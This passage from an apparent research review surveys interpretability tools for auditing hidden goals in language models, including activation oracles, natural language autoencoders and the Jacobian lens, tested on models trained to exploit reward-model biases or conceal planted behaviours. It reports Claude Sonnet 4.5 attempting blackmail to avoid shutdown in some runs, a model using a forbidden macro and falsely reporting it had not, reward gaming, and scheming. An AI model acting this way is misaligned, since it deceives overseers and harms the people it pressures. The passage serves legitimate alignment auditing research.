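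If the model acts on the five, that would be evidence against separate habits, but it could still be following one general rule, "do what reward models like", without representing a high score as an outcome. The means-and-ends tests from the grid can be adapted to this case. If a researcher tells the model that reward models now penalise chocolate, a model with a habit of adding it should keep doing so, while a model that wants a high score or follows the general rule should leave it out. Telling the model that nobody will score the conversation separates these last two, because only the rule-following model would still have a reason to do what reward models like. The training taught the model to act on the preferences in conversations with users, where normally no reward model is scoring it. A model that wanted the score would have no reason to do that unless it believed it was still in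 training, and even then the score might be a means to something else.

The audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test any of this. Their auditor, an agent built on another Claude model, succeeds if it establishes that the model knows its odd behaviours to be documented reward-model biases, and finding the invented documents is enough to establish that. But a model can know about a pattern without pursuing it, just as people may know that their accent is typical of Glasgow without speaking that way in order to sound Glaswegian.

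### Features for the habits and for what they share

Sparse autoencoders give different results on this model depending on the data they were trained on. Bricken and colleagues had found that auditing agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one whose data left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have served as a complicated way of searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on general text. It had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but agents using it found none for reward-model bias itself. This is weak evidence that the model has only a collection of habits, because a dictionary of features mostly covers concepts that are common in its training data.

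Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for reward-model bias in this model, just before the middle layer. Such features were often active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, but the researchers found none at later layers. This pattern would appear if the model turned a general aim into particular behaviours as it computed its answer, but also if it merely recalled the documents whenever it was about to respond as the assistant. Removing the general feature would help to decide between these explanations. If many otherwise unrelated preferences weakened together, they would have a common cause.

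### Asking an oracle

Sparse autoencoders leave someone to work out what each feature means. An *activation oracle* instead answers questions about activations in ordinary language. To make one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the model they wanted to study. The researcher records activations from the original model and writes a question, such as whether the text has a positive tone, with placeholder tokens in front of it. As the oracle reads the placeholders, the researcher adds the recorded activations. If the oracle's own activation at a placeholder is h and the recorded one is v, the result is

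h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

so the added vector always has the same length as the one already there.

The oracles learned from about a million examples, made up of questions about instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after a passage. None of the examples used activations from a fine-tuned model, yet the oracles could sometimes interpret such activations. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

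These results are better than before, but the oracle still failed to name the secret word about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues note that it often guesses wrongly and that nobody trained it to express uncertainty. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and each oracle saw only activations from a sentence giving a person's name. When asked about that person's favourite food, sport and so on, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

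The question can also lead an oracle to a wrong answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own, simply rewording the question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. When asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *Dreaming Vectors*, a small forum experiment with inconsistent results, constructed a vector that made an oracle report that the model was thinking of birds, but adding the vector did not make the model mention birds.

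*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the problem that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any good reader could. Baseline probes were meant to catch this. Tests on secret words are more informative than most because the secret never appears in the prompt, so the oracle can't find it by reconstructing the text.

The problem is harder to avoid when the oracle reports subgoals. In one demonstration, an oracle reads a coding model's activations at every token and describes the immediate purpose of the next piece of code before the model writes it. A description such as "check that the file exists" would be a good candidate for a subgoal. But an experienced programmer could often guess the next step from the code so far, and so could an oracle that had reconstructed that code from the activations. A fair baseline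 would be a language model that reads only the code and makes the same prediction. Even a correct description would give only the purpose of a few lines, not the model's reason for writing the program.

### Descriptions without a question

A *natural language autoencoder* describes activations without any question to suggest the answer. It consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, on the reasoning that a text from which one can recover the activation must contain much of its information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

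FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early versions began to produce garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's speculative summaries of what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

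The descriptions can mention a plan. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the couplet about the carrot, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then ended the line with one of the new words about half the time.

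The descriptions can also include a belief. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector.

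This nearly tests whether the even number was a means or an end, because the edit breaks the link between even numbers and reward but leaves the request unchanged. The even number does seem to have been a means, but its end is less clear. The model's goal may have been the reward, or it may have treated the formula as a statement of what the operator really wanted. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

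The descriptions often made false claims about the text, at about the same rate throughout training. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that isn't in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text. No similar check exists for claims about what the model believes or wants, so nobody knows whether those are false more or less often.

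In the audit of the model that pleases reward models, agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause of the model's odd behaviours without seeing any training data. A typical agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations and found the behaviour labelled as a known reward-model bias. The tool helped agents see how the odd behaviours were connected, but they did not find significantly more of them than agents without it.

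The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the fictitious Oxford paper. A description that mentions the paper could therefore come from the verbalizer's own memory, with the activation serving only as a prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as training that brings out the model's hidden knowledge. That may be good enough for an auditor, but it doesn't show that the activation encodes a goal. A useful control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from the original Haiku 3.5. If it still wrote about reward-model biases, the information could not have come from the activations.

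### Words the model is ready to say

The *Jacobian lens* produces a ranked list of single words, which leaves less room for invention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, introduces the method. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation h_ℓ at position t would change the final layer's activation at that position and every later one, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

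J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's output stage gives every word in the vocabulary a score. On average across contexts, the activation would make the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring words, now or later.

In the model that pleases reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In another model, whose training made it prone to writing malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These words fit the planted behaviours, but "reward" could represent a goal of the model, something it predicts, or the subject of the documents it was trained on.

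A single word can be misleading, because a word for an option can evidently be active without the model favouring that option. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before it answered, the top words included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", yet it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. The edit was meant to change the model's beliefs about its situation rather than its preferences. The result was therefore evidence about those preferences, because it showed what the model would sometimes do if it took the situation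 to be real.

The lens's ranked lists of words can also mislead. The lens produces top words for any activation, and in roughly the first third of the layers they are mostly noise. In its basic form, it also misses concepts that take more than one token to name. The researchers say that automatic computations, including well-practised misbehaviour, may bypass the states the lens reads. If so, it would detect objectives that the model reasons about better than it detects heuristics, and finding no suspicious words would not rule out misbehaviour.

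### Traces of the training data

Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, and this alone may make what it learned easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. It then translated this difference into words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. When steered this way, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes gave baking instructions when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

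The researchers gave this information to an agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had been trained for. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it could ask the models up to five questions, and in 82% when it could ask none. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 39%, even with 50 questions.

Twenty of these models had learned only false facts. The cake model presumably doesn't pursue cakes, but the method identifies "cakes" in it as easily as it identifies "cats" in a model trained to love cats. So when a tool identifies a model organism's planted objective, it may have detected only the topic of the training data.

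Minder and colleagues consider the trace a kind of overfitting. All the training examples share a theme, so keeping that theme constantly active helps the model predict them. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the original model's. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. In the model that pleases reward models, the descriptions mentioned reward-model bias even on generic prompts, such as a question about the model's hidden goal. This could reflect either a constantly active goal or a constantly active theme.

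The result also raises doubts about how far success on model organisms carries over to other models. Broad training, the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace, so a goal that arose during such training might be much harder to find.

### Making the organisms less artificial

The simplest remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated example for every ten made the trace much weaker, and with equal amounts the agents on average no longer identified even the broad purpose. But mixing made Llama 3.2 1B learn the planted facts less well, and a model organism that has barely learned its objective is also an unfair test.

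With this doubt in mind, Karvonen and colleagues made ordinary chat 90% of the training data for their secret-word models, and the oracle still did better than earlier methods. They also tested models trained to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, with ordinary chat as half the training data. An agent using the oracle scored 2 out of 5 on these models, meaning it recognised the subject of the advice. Most of the models behaved normally on other subjects, so there may have been no general misalignment left to find. The score shows that the oracle can detect a topic, as the sceptical explanation predicts.

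Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training instead. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Half of the 56 models learned from documents describing the behaviour, and half from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained all the models not to confess, using one of two methods for each. An agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

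| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Records of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| A second model that writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| A second model that sets up prompts for the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

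The best tools worked without access to the models' internals. Tools that used internals, including oracles and sparse autoencoders, raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if interpretability tools partly detect traces of documents. But the agent may also have used the tools badly, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that it could fail to draw the right conclusion even when a tool produced relevant evidence.

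Some evidence comes from models in which nobody planted anything. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning the user's supposed first language long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The tool had pointed to a real cause, although its descriptions concerned a belief about the user rather than a goal.

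Another case comes closer to showing a goal. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added a variable stating that it had not. The descriptions treated the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model never wrote that this was its purpose. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a related change during training meant only to improve a model's capabilities, in which the model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions. A narrow dataset is a less likely explanation in such cases. But the models' true objectives aren't known, so we can't tell whether the model pursued reward for its own sake.

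### Small agents with known rewards

An alternative is to start with agents so small that researchers can hope to understand them completely. Garriga-Alonso described this approach in his talk on planning. He builds toy models with a known reward, tests whether probes can recover it, tries the same probes on more realistic models, and uses the results to design better toy models. He found it very easy to work out how his first toy models planned, and he came to regard them as unrealistic.

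In an interview with Filan (2025), he described what he hoped to find in larger networks. A network that plans would represent several possible futures, score each by how desirable it was, and act on the one with the highest score. A researcher who didn't understand how the network represents the futures or calculates the scores could still look for the place where it picks the largest of several numbers. The researcher might then be able to use the scores to tell when the network predicted a large reward, and might disable its long-term goals by setting the scores to zero.

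Filan objected that a system could give 1,000 points to any action that involves waving its left arm, and it too would pick the action with the highest score without having a long-term goal. Garriga-Alonso replied that networks would probably store such short-term goals as ready-made skills. The scores would also bring back the problem of telling means from ends, since a score for an imagined future could be an expected value rather than a reward.

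He had doubts of his own by then. He was mainly concerned about *scheming*, in which an AI system hides its intentions from developers or users to achieve its goals. He had assumed that scheming requires carefully comparing possible futures. But a system might only need to reason that it must appear aligned now or lose its chance later, and then do whatever looks aligned at the moment. A search for scored plans could miss this kind of scheming.

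The Sokoban network, with 1.29 million parameters, was the programme's next step. Garriga-Alonso had also examined a maze-solving network, which had learned to fill in dead ends by treating any square with walls on three sides as another wall, and repeating this until only the route to the target was left. This is a kind of planning, but it works only in mazes without loops. Sokoban has too many possible positions for a network to give each its own activation, so he expected the game to require a more general method. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network learned to pace in circles on difficult levels, which gave it extra time to compute. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues) later presented the network as a model organism for mesa-optimizers. Its competing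 routes partly fit the hypothesis, but the strength of each is spread along the route instead of forming one score per finished plan.

"Known reward" also means something different for the Sokoban network than for a toy model. A toy model has its reward built in, so the researcher knows what it pursues. For the Sokoban network, the researchers knew only what the training had rewarded, and the network turned out not to encode the penalty for each move. A benchmark that used the training reward as its answer key would have penalized a probe for correctly finding no such penalty. The same can happen with language models, where the known objective is the one that the training was meant to produce.

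A similar effort, *notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents*, defines an internal objective as the information an agent uses to distinguish actions that lead to its target from actions that don't. On this definition, the location of a key qualifies whether the key is the agent's final goal or only a means of reaching the exit behind a locked door. A toy benchmark for final goals would therefore need at least two agents, one with a built-in reward for the exit and one with a built-in reward for the key, that behave identically while the door is locked, and a method would pass only if it could tell them apart before either agent opened the door.
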